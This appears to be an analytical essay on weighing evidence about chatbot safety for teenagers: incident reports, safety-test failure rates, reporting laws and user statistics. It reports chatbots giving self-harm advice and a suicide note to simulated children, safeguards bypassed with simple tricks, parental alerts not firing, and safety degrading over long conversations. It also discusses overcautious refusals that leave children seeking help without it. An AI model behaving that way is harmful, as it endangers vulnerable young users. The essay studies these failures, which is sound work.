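Users change as well. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment and can vary considerably from one user to another. A trial with 17-year-old volunteers in a supervised classroom provides little evidence about a chatbot's safety for 13-year-olds using it alone at home late at night.

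### How harm comes to light

The premise that somebody would have noticed is the weakest of the four. Adam Raine's parents learned of his conversations with ChatGPT only after his death. In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, his father, Matthew Raine (2025), said the family had no idea that Adam was suicidal and had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. They "only found out by chance," when they got into his phone about a week after he died, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media.

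The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Adam's parents filed their lawsuit more than four months after his death in April 2025. If someone were harmed on 18 August 2026, the day ChatGPT for Teens launched, and the case took as long to surface, the public would not hear of it until late December. By then, the model that generated the replies would have been out of date for over two months.

Raine also told the senators that OpenAI's systems flag messages like his son's for self-harm, but that the company did not call parents or the authorities, or report such cases to regulators. OpenAI has since introduced alerts for parents with linked accounts. If Raine is right, a company can have strong signs of danger in its records and still truthfully say that it knows of no incident, because nobody has checked what happened to the user.

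A case like this becomes known only after several steps. Somebody has to get into the phone or the account, and the conversations must still be there. Whoever reads them has to see a connection with the harm, and then be willing to tell the company, a court or a journalist. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 80%, 50% and 25% (invented figures), only 5% of cases would become known.

A death makes people look for a cause, but other harms often don't. A girl who eats less and less while a chatbot praises her self-control may become ill, see a doctor and recover without anyone asking what she had been typing. A boy who is ashamed of a sexual role-play has a strong reason to delete it. Someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may not think that anything is wrong. People therefore probably notice a much larger share of some harms than of others, and a company that has heard about a suicide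 can't assume that it would also hear about dependence.

Many of the publicly known cases came out through lawsuits. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy group, announced three more against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group had already filed a dozen. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the rate of harm. It can undercount harm because families who sue have usually found the conversations, found a lawyer and accepted the publicity, and others may do none of these things. It can also overstate harm, since a lawsuit doesn't prove that the chatbot was the cause, and a burst of news coverage can bring more cases forward while the danger stays the same.

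### Adjusting the bound for harms nobody notices

The rule of three is easy to adjust for under-reporting. If a conversation causes harm with probability *p*, and people notice a fraction *d* of harms, then a conversation leads to a noticed harm with probability *p* × *d*. After *n* conversations with no noticed harms, the upper bound on *p* × *d* is 3/*n*, so the upper bound on *p* is 3/(*nd*).

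| Share of harms noticed (*d*) | Upper bound after 4,000 conversations with no noticed harm | Harmful conversations this allows in 50 million | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.075% | 37,500 | 3 million |
| 50% | 0.15% | 75,000 | 6 million |
| 10% | 0.75% | 375,000 | 30 million |
| 1% | 7.5% | 3,750,000 | 300 million |

A company with a very popular chatbot can reasonably argue that heavy use makes up for poor noticing, but this applies only to the possible rate of harm, not to the possible number of victims so far. If a billion independent conversations produce no noticed harms, and each harm has only a 0.1% chance of being noticed (*d*), the upper bound on the rate is 3 in a million. That still allows for 3,000 harmful conversations. In general, up to 3/*d* harms could have happened without anyone noticing, however large the number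 of conversations (*n*) is.

Developers can't determine *d* from the reports alone, and if it is close to zero for some hazard, a clean record is almost no evidence of safety from that hazard. Injuries go unreported even in American road crashes, which leave a damaged car and often involve the police and an insurer. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of these injuries are unreported, which would make the true rate 103 per 100 million miles rather than the reported 77.

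Drugs are a closer comparison, since a side effect can look like an ordinary illness. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, but have known for decades that only some side effects are reported. A doctor may not suspect the drug, or may be too busy to file a report. Even so, the doctor usually knows what the patient is taking and which side effects to look for, whereas a doctor who treats a teenager for anorexia or depression may not know that the teenager uses a chatbot.

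### Reporting duties in 2026

American states have begun to require some reporting. Twelve have passed laws on "companion chatbots", according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Three of the laws are in force, in New York, California and Hawaii, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, but companies don't have to submit annual reports until 2027, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, so it has not yet produced any required reports.

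California's reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, while Washington and Oregon will make companies publish theirs online, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The Washington and Oregon laws take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). In Oregon, a company must state how many times in the past year it referred users to a suicide and crisis hotline. According to the law firm Miller Nash, it must also describe its protocols for intervening and how clinical best practice informs the chatbot's response if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

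These reports will be useful, but they count referrals, not harms. A chatbot refers a user to a hotline when it detects a crisis, so one that missed every crisis would have zero referrals and might look like the safest on the market. A rise in referrals from one year to the next could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had got better at detecting distress, or that more people were using it.

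The laws may also leave out some of the chatbots that teenagers use most. Tobey and colleagues note that most of the laws cover only bots with human-like traits. McQue reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) that technology companies are seeking wording that exempts some of their key products.

California has since gone further with a law named after Adam Raine, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) says the law will make companies assess the risks to children before they release new products. Such an assessment could catch a problem before anyone is hurt, but it can't show how many people a product already on sale has harmed.

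### When a clean record is good evidence

A lack of reported incidents is much stronger evidence of safety when the company knows how much people have used the product, looks for harm instead of waiting for reports, keeps the product stable, and limits its claim to a harm that is hard to miss. Suppose a company leaves one version of its teen mode unchanged for three months. It draws 30,000 conversations at random, no more than one per teenager, and trained reviewers read each one in full, looking for sexual role-play. The company has secretly mixed in some invented examples, and the reviewers catch 90% of these but find no real ones.

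Here *d* is about 0.9, if the invented examples are as hard to spot as real ones. The upper bound is 3/(30,000 × 0.9), or about 1 in 9,000 conversations. That is strong evidence about one hazard in one version, though there could still be up to about 5,600 such conversations in 50 million. The sample would leave out teenagers whom the company has mistaken for adults. The method also intrudes on privacy, because strangers would read what teenagers had typed in confidence.

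It would work less well for emotional dependence, which builds up gradually. The company would have to follow the same teenagers for months and ask them about their sleep, their friends and how they feel when they can't use the chatbot.

Even a record that nobody has checked carefully can rule out very high rates of harm. If a chatbot seriously injured one in a hundred teenage users each year, a large school where everyone used it would have several cases a year, and teachers, parents and hospital doctors would probably start discussing them. But a rate of one in 50,000 would mean 20 serious injuries a year among a million teenage users, spread over so many towns that each family might think its own case was the only one.

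## Safety test results as evidence

A company that waits for reports learns about a failure only after a teenager has encountered it, and often doesn't learn about it at all. In a safety test, testers look for failures by sending the chatbot prepared messages and counting the replies that break a rule. Developers publish their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model, and advocacy groups run their own tests. Between August and November 2026, tests of ChatGPT's behaviour with minors produced failure rates from about 1% to 82%, all of which could be correct.

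### How a test is made

To test how its chatbot treats teenagers with eating disorders, a developer first has to write a rule for judging replies, such as "the reply must not help a minor lose weight by unsafe means". A stricter rule might also require the chatbot to suggest talking to an adult, and more replies from the same set would then fail.

Next the developer needs test messages. Testers can write them, generate them with a language model, adapt them from older tests or take them from real conversations. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) adapted 200 messages from public collections of harmful prompts, rewriting them to sound like children aged 7 to 12 or teenagers aged 13 to 17. OpenAI starts from difficult conversations that people have had with ChatGPT.

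Testers also choose the model version, the settings, the age on the account, and whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including filters and parental alerts. Because replies vary, they must also decide how many times to send each message. If a message gets a bad reply one time in 20, a tester who sends it once has a 5% chance of seeing a failure, while one who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one.

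People or another language model then grade the replies. Most graders record only a pass or a fail, but Jiao and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5 that separates a firm, explained refusal from a vague one. If 10 of 200 replies fail, the failure rate is 5%, but allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. That range applies only to messages like those in the test, which may be very different from the messages teenagers send.

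### OpenAI's scores for users under 18

OpenAI published its first scores from safety tests covering minors on 6 August 2026, twelve days before it announced ChatGPT for Teens. The scores appeared in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for two new models, Sol and the smaller Luna. A score of 1 would mean every reply met OpenAI's rules for under-18s.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Luna's failures per 100 |
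|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 | 2.3 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 1.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 | 7.3 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 | 13.3 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 | 14.3 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 19.0 |

OpenAI describes these results as strong, although both new models failed almost one in five of the eating disorder cases. But OpenAI chose some of its hardest examples for the test, and it warns that the scores don't estimate how often failing replies occur in typical use.

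In the card, OpenAI also says it found no statistically significant differences between the new models and the versions of GPT-5.5. If that includes eating disorders, where the score rose from 0.635 to 0.808, the test was probably small, because a rise that large would normally be significant with more than about 50 independent conversations per model. Even if a model passed all 50 conversations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 6%, by the rule of three.

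In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, the company's most capable model, beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These scores apply only to Astra. On 7 October, OpenAI published a separate card for two other models in the family, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which has its own section on users under 18.

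Cards are hard to compare with one another. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test conversations over time, and says that scores from different cards are generally not comparable unless it prints them side by side. The models also change quickly, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to the GPT-6 Luna card on 29 October. A parent who read in September that OpenAI's newest model was safer for minors in every category should not have assumed the same of the whole GPT-6 family.

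### What outside testers found

The most detailed outside test comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that assesses AI products. In July and early August 2026, its staff tested ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers, so when ChatGPT for Teens launched they could send the same prompts again and compare the results. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

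*ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports that some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It also became more likely to encourage struggling teenagers to talk to a trusted adult.

ChatGPT did worse at recognising when a teenager needed professional help after its teen mode launched than before. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives the before-and-after figures. On prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as calling for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought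 necessary. The Youth AI Safety Institute requires a score of 95% on five severe harms that it calls Red Lines, and ChatGPT fell short on three.

From this one set of tests, a reader could conclude that ChatGPT missed a quarter of crises or that it missed three-quarters. The testers probably counted several kinds of help as a crisis referral, and a hotline is only one of them. The strength of the evidence for a real fall from 33% to 23% also depends on how many prompts the reviewers had marked. With 100 independent replies in each round, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. With 400 in each round, it would do so about one time in 600.

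OpenAI told Fried that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice, and that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources being displayed to users under 18 over the same period. The test results and OpenAI's data may both be right. Suppose teenagers had 1,000 conversations that needed a hotline before the launch and 2,000 after it. If ChatGPT named one in 33% of the first group and 23% of the second, the number of displays would rise from 330 to 460, while the chance that a teenager in crisis saw one would fall by almost a third. To settle this, OpenAI would have to publish how often ChatGPT gave a hotline in conversations that needed one.

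The testers also tried to trigger the alerts that OpenAI promises to parents. They discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, in some cases for an hour, and no parent received an alert. The wider testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

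OpenAI instead says that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. That would also explain why only older accounts, which had linked long before, produced alerts. Fowler replies that alerts also failed well after that period. Those later failures matter more because the linking delay cannot explain them. But even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links to a child's account in the evening may have no working alerts that night.

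The age prediction test is less conclusive. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into teen mode. The test shows that a 13-year-old can hint at their age for days, and then state it, while remaining in the adult product, though OpenAI says that users get some extra protection in the meantime. A one-week test could not show whether the system would have moved the accounts later, because OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals.

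Testers and developers sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as a failure. Testers found that a teenager could easily leave Study mode during hours a parent had set for it, and counted this as a failure. OpenAI told Fried that it had designed the feature that way after consulting teenagers and education experts.

In November, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published much worse figures in its report *Safety Not Found*. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82% when the group used simple ways of getting round the safeguards. The harmful replies included advice on self-harm and a farewell letter for a supposed 13-year-old. ChatGPT almost never notified a parent. OpenAI's point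 that accounts take time to link could also explain the missing notifications here, but not the harmful replies.

The group argues that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". No general-purpose chatbot could meet that standard, so a reader who accepts it doesn't need the 41% figure. But the figure and the way the group chose its messages both matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know how large the risk is.

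### Why the failure rates differ so much

| Test | Messages | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI, August (GPT-5.6 Luna) | Hard cases based on real conversations | A reply that broke OpenAI's rules for minors | 1.6% to 19%, depending on the category |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, after the launch | Prompts sent from teen accounts | A missed crisis referral | More than 25% |
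| *Safety Not Found* | Messages from simulated children | A reply the group judged harmful | 41% |
| *Safety Not Found*, with bypasses | The same kind of test, with simple bypasses | The same | 82% |

The main reason for the differences is the choice of messages. A chatbot's overall failure rate is an average of its failure rates on different kinds of message, weighted by how common each kind is. If ordinary messages fail at a rate of *a* and hard ones at a rate of *b*, and a share *h* of messages are hard, the overall rate is

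(1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *b*.

In a test made up entirely of hard messages, *h* is 1. Suppose a chatbot replies badly to 40% of hard messages and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones, and that one in 2,000 of the messages teenagers send is hard. Its failure rate on the test would be 40%, but teenagers would get a bad reply about once in 4,800 messages. If they sent ten million messages a day, the chatbot would give about 2,100 bad replies a day, nearly all of them to the teenagers who most needed a good reply.

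Testers have good reason to choose hard messages. Random homework questions would produce almost no failures, so a developer would learn very little about what to fix. But a test built from past failures can make a new model look better than it is, because it contains the older models' mistakes but not yet the ones characteristic of the new model. OpenAI, for example, built its general tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies.

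Test results also depend on who types the messages. Outside testers are usually adults posing as teenagers. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes an earlier investigation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which testers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. An adult with a script states the danger more clearly than most teenagers would and keeps going after a refusal. A real 13-year-old might hint at the problem once while asking for homework help, then change the subject. Adult testers may therefore find failures that few teenagers would encounter and miss those that occur when a teenager only hints at a problem.

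New accounts also differ from a teenager's own account because they have no memories saved from earlier chats, and OpenAI's systems have had little time to estimate the user's age. A teenager's chat history might make ChatGPT more likely to recognize a crisis, or months of warm, indulgent conversation might make a careless reply more likely.

The results also depend on whether testers examine the model or the product. OpenAI ran its general tests in August on the model without ChatGPT's safeguards, so a filter in the product might have stopped some of the failures. It ran the under-18 tests of GPT-6 Astra with the protections for minors in place. The outside testers used the finished product, which is closer to what a teenager gets.

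Graders make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose an automated grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly fails 1% of good ones. If 20% of the replies are bad, the measured failure rate will be 18.8%, which is close to the true rate. If only 0.1% are bad, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and most of the replies the grader fails will be fine. A grader that never failed a good reply but missed half of the bad ones would instead give a rate of 0.05%, half the true rate. Before a company can use automated grading to claim a very low failure rate, people therefore have to check a large sample of the replies the grader passed as well as those it failed.

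### When refusing is the wrong answer

A chatbot that refused every message could get a perfect score on most safety tests. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that many child safety tests treat refusal as the safe reply without checking whether it is. They cite earlier work on young people's reluctance to seek help and warn that a refusal can become another barrier.

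Researchers interviewed 19 people who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. They chose 12 scenarios from a set of 100 that were based on documented harms to children. The 12 covered problems such as abuse, bullying, eating disorders and isolation. Each practitioner saw two or three messages from an imagined child, each with two real chatbot replies side by side. The practitioners explained how they would have answered the child, then judged whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or much the same.

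The practitioners found that some replies looked appropriate but could do harm. They preferred replies that explained the risks, asked about the child's situation and directed the child to a trusted person. They thought a chatbot should lead to human help, not replace it. They did not always agree on what a good reply was, which is a problem for any test that needs one correct answer.

The study can't show how often chatbots leave children worse off. The researchers picked pairs of replies for their differences in length, in whether they refused and in whether they recommended outside help. Each conversation had only one message and one reply, and the replies came from the models of summer 2025, when the interviews took place. The practitioners were also predicting how a child would react. Their predictions may be good, but the researchers didn't follow any children to check them.

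Even so, the criticism applies to several published tests. Cha and colleagues mention one that treats "What happens if someone drinks too much alcohol at a party?" as a question a chatbot should not answer. A 15-year-old whose friend has passed out needs the answer quickly, even if the question might be out of place in a maths lesson. Jiao and colleagues share part of this concern, pointing out that a child who gets a vague refusal may keep asking, and that a clear warning and a suggestion to consult an adult may work better. But their test consists of adversarial messages, so it provides little evidence of how a chatbot responds to a frightened child who asks in good faith.

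Developers can also measure excessive refusal. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra turned down legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, and reports that it was safer on harmful requests and more helpful on harmless ones than earlier models. These results do not settle what the chatbot should do when a child who needs help makes a dangerous request, which is the case that worried the practitioners.

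### What happens in long conversations

Most safety tests use a single message or a short exchange. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give a reply that broke its rules many messages later.

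A test made of single messages cannot show how a chatbot behaves late in a long conversation. By the two-hundredth message, the model's input includes a long record of the chatbot's own sympathy and agreement. If the chatbot has gone along with a user's view of things for an hour, its most likely next response may be to go along with it again.

OpenAI has since changed both its tests and its product. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. By August 2026, the company was also using software to simulate users who respond to what ChatGPT says and try to draw it into bad replies over a long exchange. For GPT-6 Astra, it tested conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and added a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI reports significant gains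 on these tests.

Progress has not been steady, however. In the August simulations of self-harm, which were not specific to minors, the share of replies that followed the rules fell from 96.7% for the older model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages count individual replies, but a single bad reply in a long conversation can harm a user in crisis. If each of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies had an independent 9.9% chance of breaking the rules, 65% of its ten-reply conversations would include at least one that did, compared with 29% for the older model. The real shares are probably lower, because failures probably cluster in certain conversations.

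OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in a trial with real users and would investigate why the two results disagreed. The simulated users may have been unrealistically persistent, and the trial may also have included too few long conversations about self-harm to reveal a difference. The outside tests don't settle this, though the hour-long conversations without a parental alert suggest that at least one safeguard was still weak in such conversations.

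### From the test to real users

Developers need to know what will happen when millions of people use a model, but they can test only a tiny fraction of the messages those people will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to get more information from each test message, by estimating the probability that it will produce a bad reply rather than recording only a pass or a fail. A message with a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer will almost always pass, but it is far more worrying than one with a 1-in-a-trillion chance.

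Jones and colleagues then looked at the riskiest messages in the sample, meaning those most likely to produce the bad reply. The highest probability tends to rise as more messages are tested, and they showed that it rises in a regular way. In a simplified example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 messages has a 0.01% chance of producing the bad reply, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1% chance. A developer who saw that pattern could predict that the riskiest of 100,000 messages would have about a 10% chance. The real method transforms the probabilities mathematically so that the riskiest ones fall roughly on a straight line, and then extends the line.

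The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many messages as the researchers had tested, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry. A developer could therefore use 10,000 test messages to say something useful about 10 million, even if every reply in the test had passed. But the method depends on users sending the same kinds of message as the testers did. If the sample contains no 14-year-olds who talk to the chatbot for three hours at night, the forecast will not cover them.

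Developers can get a more realistic sample by drawing it from real use. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described such a method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last reply, had a new model write another and graded it. The conversations keep their natural mixture of homework, gossip and distress, so the measured rate of problems is much closer to what users would encounter. The researchers were looking for problems such as deception by the model, but a developer could do the same with conversations from teen accounts.

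Replayed conversations are also limited because the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model. A new model that was warmer from the start might have led the teenager to write different messages, which the replay doesn't contain. Only a trial with real users captures this effect, and it exposes them to the risk that the developer is trying to measure.

A good reply may also fail to help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical problems and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned some to use one of three language models and let the rest, the control group, use whatever they normally would. When given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.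 People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases on their own, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than the control group.

Some people left out important symptoms, and some received the right suggestion but did not recognise it among several others. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with simulated participants, whose results did not predict how real people would fare. Any test that uses software to play a teenager may have the same problem.

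The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. The participants were adults describing invented illnesses, and none were in distress. These differences make the figures a poor guide to how chatbots would serve teenagers in 2026. But there is little reason to think that a frightened 14-year-old would describe a problem more completely than a calm adult with the facts on a sheet of paper. A teenager might also stop reading before reaching a hotline number in the fourth paragraph of a reply that might pass a safety test.

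### Why a few failures can outweigh thousands of passes

The missed parental alerts illustrate how a small test can show that a safeguard is unreliable. "More than a dozen" accounts means at least 13, and none produced an alert. If alerts caught half of such conversations, the chance of 13 misses in a row would be 1 in 8,192. If they caught 90%, it would be 1 in 10 trillion. Solving (1 − *r*)¹³ = 0.05, the same equation as for a clean record, gives a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the alerts' reliability. So if the accounts were independent trials, the alerts worked too rarely in conditions like these to be called reliable.

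The 13 accounts may not have been independent tests. If unfinished linking caused every failure, they all show the same fault and disprove only the claim that alerts work in the first few hours after linking. The Youth AI Safety Institute could strengthen its case by publishing how long each account had been linked when the conversation began.

Showing that alerts do work takes far more evidence. To demonstrate at the same confidence that they catch 99% of crises, a tester would have to stage 299 independent crises and see an alert every time. Testing replies requires even larger numbers. If all of the Institute's 4,000 or so prompts had produced good replies, a tester could have concluded from the rule of three that the failure rate was below about 1 in 1,300, but only for similar prompts. If a million teenagers each sent one such message a week, that rate could still mean 750 bad replies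 a week.

A failed test generalizes to real use more easily than a passed one. If a tester using an ordinary teen account gets a harmful reply, a teenager who typed the same words could get it too, even if the tester's messages weren't typical. A pass shows only that the chatbot replied well to a particular message on one occasion.

How much a failure disproves depends on the claim. One bad conversation would refute Meta's "will not engage", but even the 82% in *Safety Not Found* does not contradict OpenAI's "designed to reduce exposure". The promise of "stronger built-in safety protections" is easier to test, because the Institute sent the same prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT became more likely to send teenagers to a trusted adult but less likely to give them a hotline number. Whether the protections are stronger overall depends on which of these helps a teenager in crisis more,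 and neither OpenAI nor the Institute has measured that.

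## Statistics on harm among users

Tests on simulated teenagers show how a chatbot replies, but not what happens to the teenagers who use it. To find out, a company can look at statistics about its users. These may describe how people use the product, how many of them are in distress, how often the chatbot replies badly to those people, or how much harm it causes or prevents. Only the last is direct evidence of whether the product is safe, and the others can change while the amount of harm stays the same.

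| Quantity | Example | How it can change while harm stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Average minutes a day | More pupils use the chatbot for homework |
| Distress among users | Share who show signs of suicidal planning | More people who are already in distress sign up |
| Bad replies | Share of replies that break a rule | The developer rewrites the rule |
| Harm caused or prevented | Injuries among users, minus those the same people would have suffered without the chatbot | It can't |

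### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a crisis. OpenAI published it on 27 October 2025, thirteen days after Sam Altman wrote that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues. It also reports how often an updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules in three sets of difficult conversations, each with more than 1,000 examples. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to 21st Century Tech's *AI Usage Accelerates for Businesses While Presenting Youth Challenges*.

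| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million | Compliant replies on the hard test set, old GPT-5 → new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% |

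Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them twice.

The user figures measure distress. As OpenAI points out, emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many who are thinking about suicide. There would be about 1.2 million such users whether ChatGPT had harmed no one or had made thousands of them worse.

The figures also cover a single week. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The true yearly share is somewhere between the two. The government survey in which 20.4% of American high school students had considered attempting suicide covered a much longer period than a week, so comparing it with the weekly figure doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are less troubled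 than other people.

OpenAI finds these users with software, and false alarms can distort a count of something this rare just as they distort a low failure rate in a safety test. The company acknowledges the problem in a footnote. Suppose the software catches a share *s* of the real cases and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. If it flags a share *m* of all users, the true share is

(*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

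If *m* is 0.15% and the software catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, the true share would be 0.06%, or about 500,000 people, and two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. If the software catches only half of real cases but wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, the true share would be 0.28%, or about 2.2 million people. OpenAI published neither error rate and didn't say whether it had corrected for them.

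### Why 1.2 million times 9% is the wrong sum

On OpenAI's suicide and self-harm test, 91% of replies complied with the company's rules. The test is made up of hard cases, and OpenAI warns that such error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The 1.2 million people were having ordinary conversations, most of them probably easier to answer well. Applying the test's 9% noncompliance rate to them therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 108,000 suicidal people a week.

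The two numbers are also in different units, people and test results, and a person in crisis may receive one reply or a hundred. If each reply to these users had a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules in real use, and each user received five replies a week, about 6,000 people would get at least one bad reply that week. With a 1% chance and 20 replies each, about 218,000 would. Both calculations treat replies as independent. The figure of 108,000 could therefore be far too high or far too low.

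Even a correct count of people who received bad replies would not show how many were harmed. OpenAI grades each reply on several conditions, so a kind and sensible reply might fail because it lacked something the rules required. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies on these subjects agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In the same post, OpenAI estimates that its update and other safeguards cut the rate of non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, which is closer to the kind of figure a regulator would want. That is a large improvement if the measurement is sound, but OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad replies.

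### What the critics wanted to see

Steven Adler led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021. In *Moral hazard*, DT Next's reprint of his New York Times essay, he objects that OpenAI gave no earlier rates of suicidal thinking and psychosis among its users, so nobody could tell whether the rates had improved. He wants companies to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other kinds of safety data.

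Adler is right that one week's figure can't support a claim of progress. OpenAI did compare the new model's replies with the old one's, which partly answers his objection, but a model can reply better while more of its users fall ill. Earlier rates alone would not have been enough to show progress either, because the users change too. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, published in October 2026, puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion. If that is also a weekly count, and if none of the 400 million newcomers showed signs of suicidal planning, the share of users who did would have fallen from 0.15% to 0.10% without anyone getting better.

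Georgetown Law (2025) published a more detailed critique by three former officials of American consumer protection agencies. They object that OpenAI didn't explain why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, or describe in detail how it identified the conversations. OpenAI also didn't commit to updating the figures regularly, and warned that future ones might not be comparable. The method of identifying conversations matters most, because if OpenAI widened its definition of suicidal planning, the rate would rise even if users hadn't changed.

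OpenAI can reasonably defend changing its definitions as it learns more, since keeping a poor definition for the sake of comparison would mean continuing to publish poor figures. But it could apply both the old and new definitions to the same week's conversations, which would show how much of any change in the figures came from the definition.

The October 2025 post gives no separate figures for minors, so a parent can't assume that the 0.15% applies to them. Teenagers may be in distress more or less often than adults, may express it differently, and may tell a chatbot things that an adult would tell a doctor. Any figure for minors would also depend on age prediction, because a 15-year-old whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult would be counted as one.

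### What OpenAI told the states about teenagers

When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, the company responded partly with statistics about use. It said that nearly nine in ten teen users turn to ChatGPT for learning and similar purposes, and that teens spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures don't rule out Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends. A chatbot could do that to a teenager who also uses it for homework and spends ten minutes a day on it.

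The "nearly nine in ten" figure does not measure what else those teenagers do with ChatGPT. It would include a boy who used ChatGPT both for homework and to talk about suicide. Many teenagers must have used chatbots for more than one purpose, because in the Pew survey by McClain and colleagues, the shares who had used them for information, schoolwork and fun add up to far more than the 64% who had used them at all.

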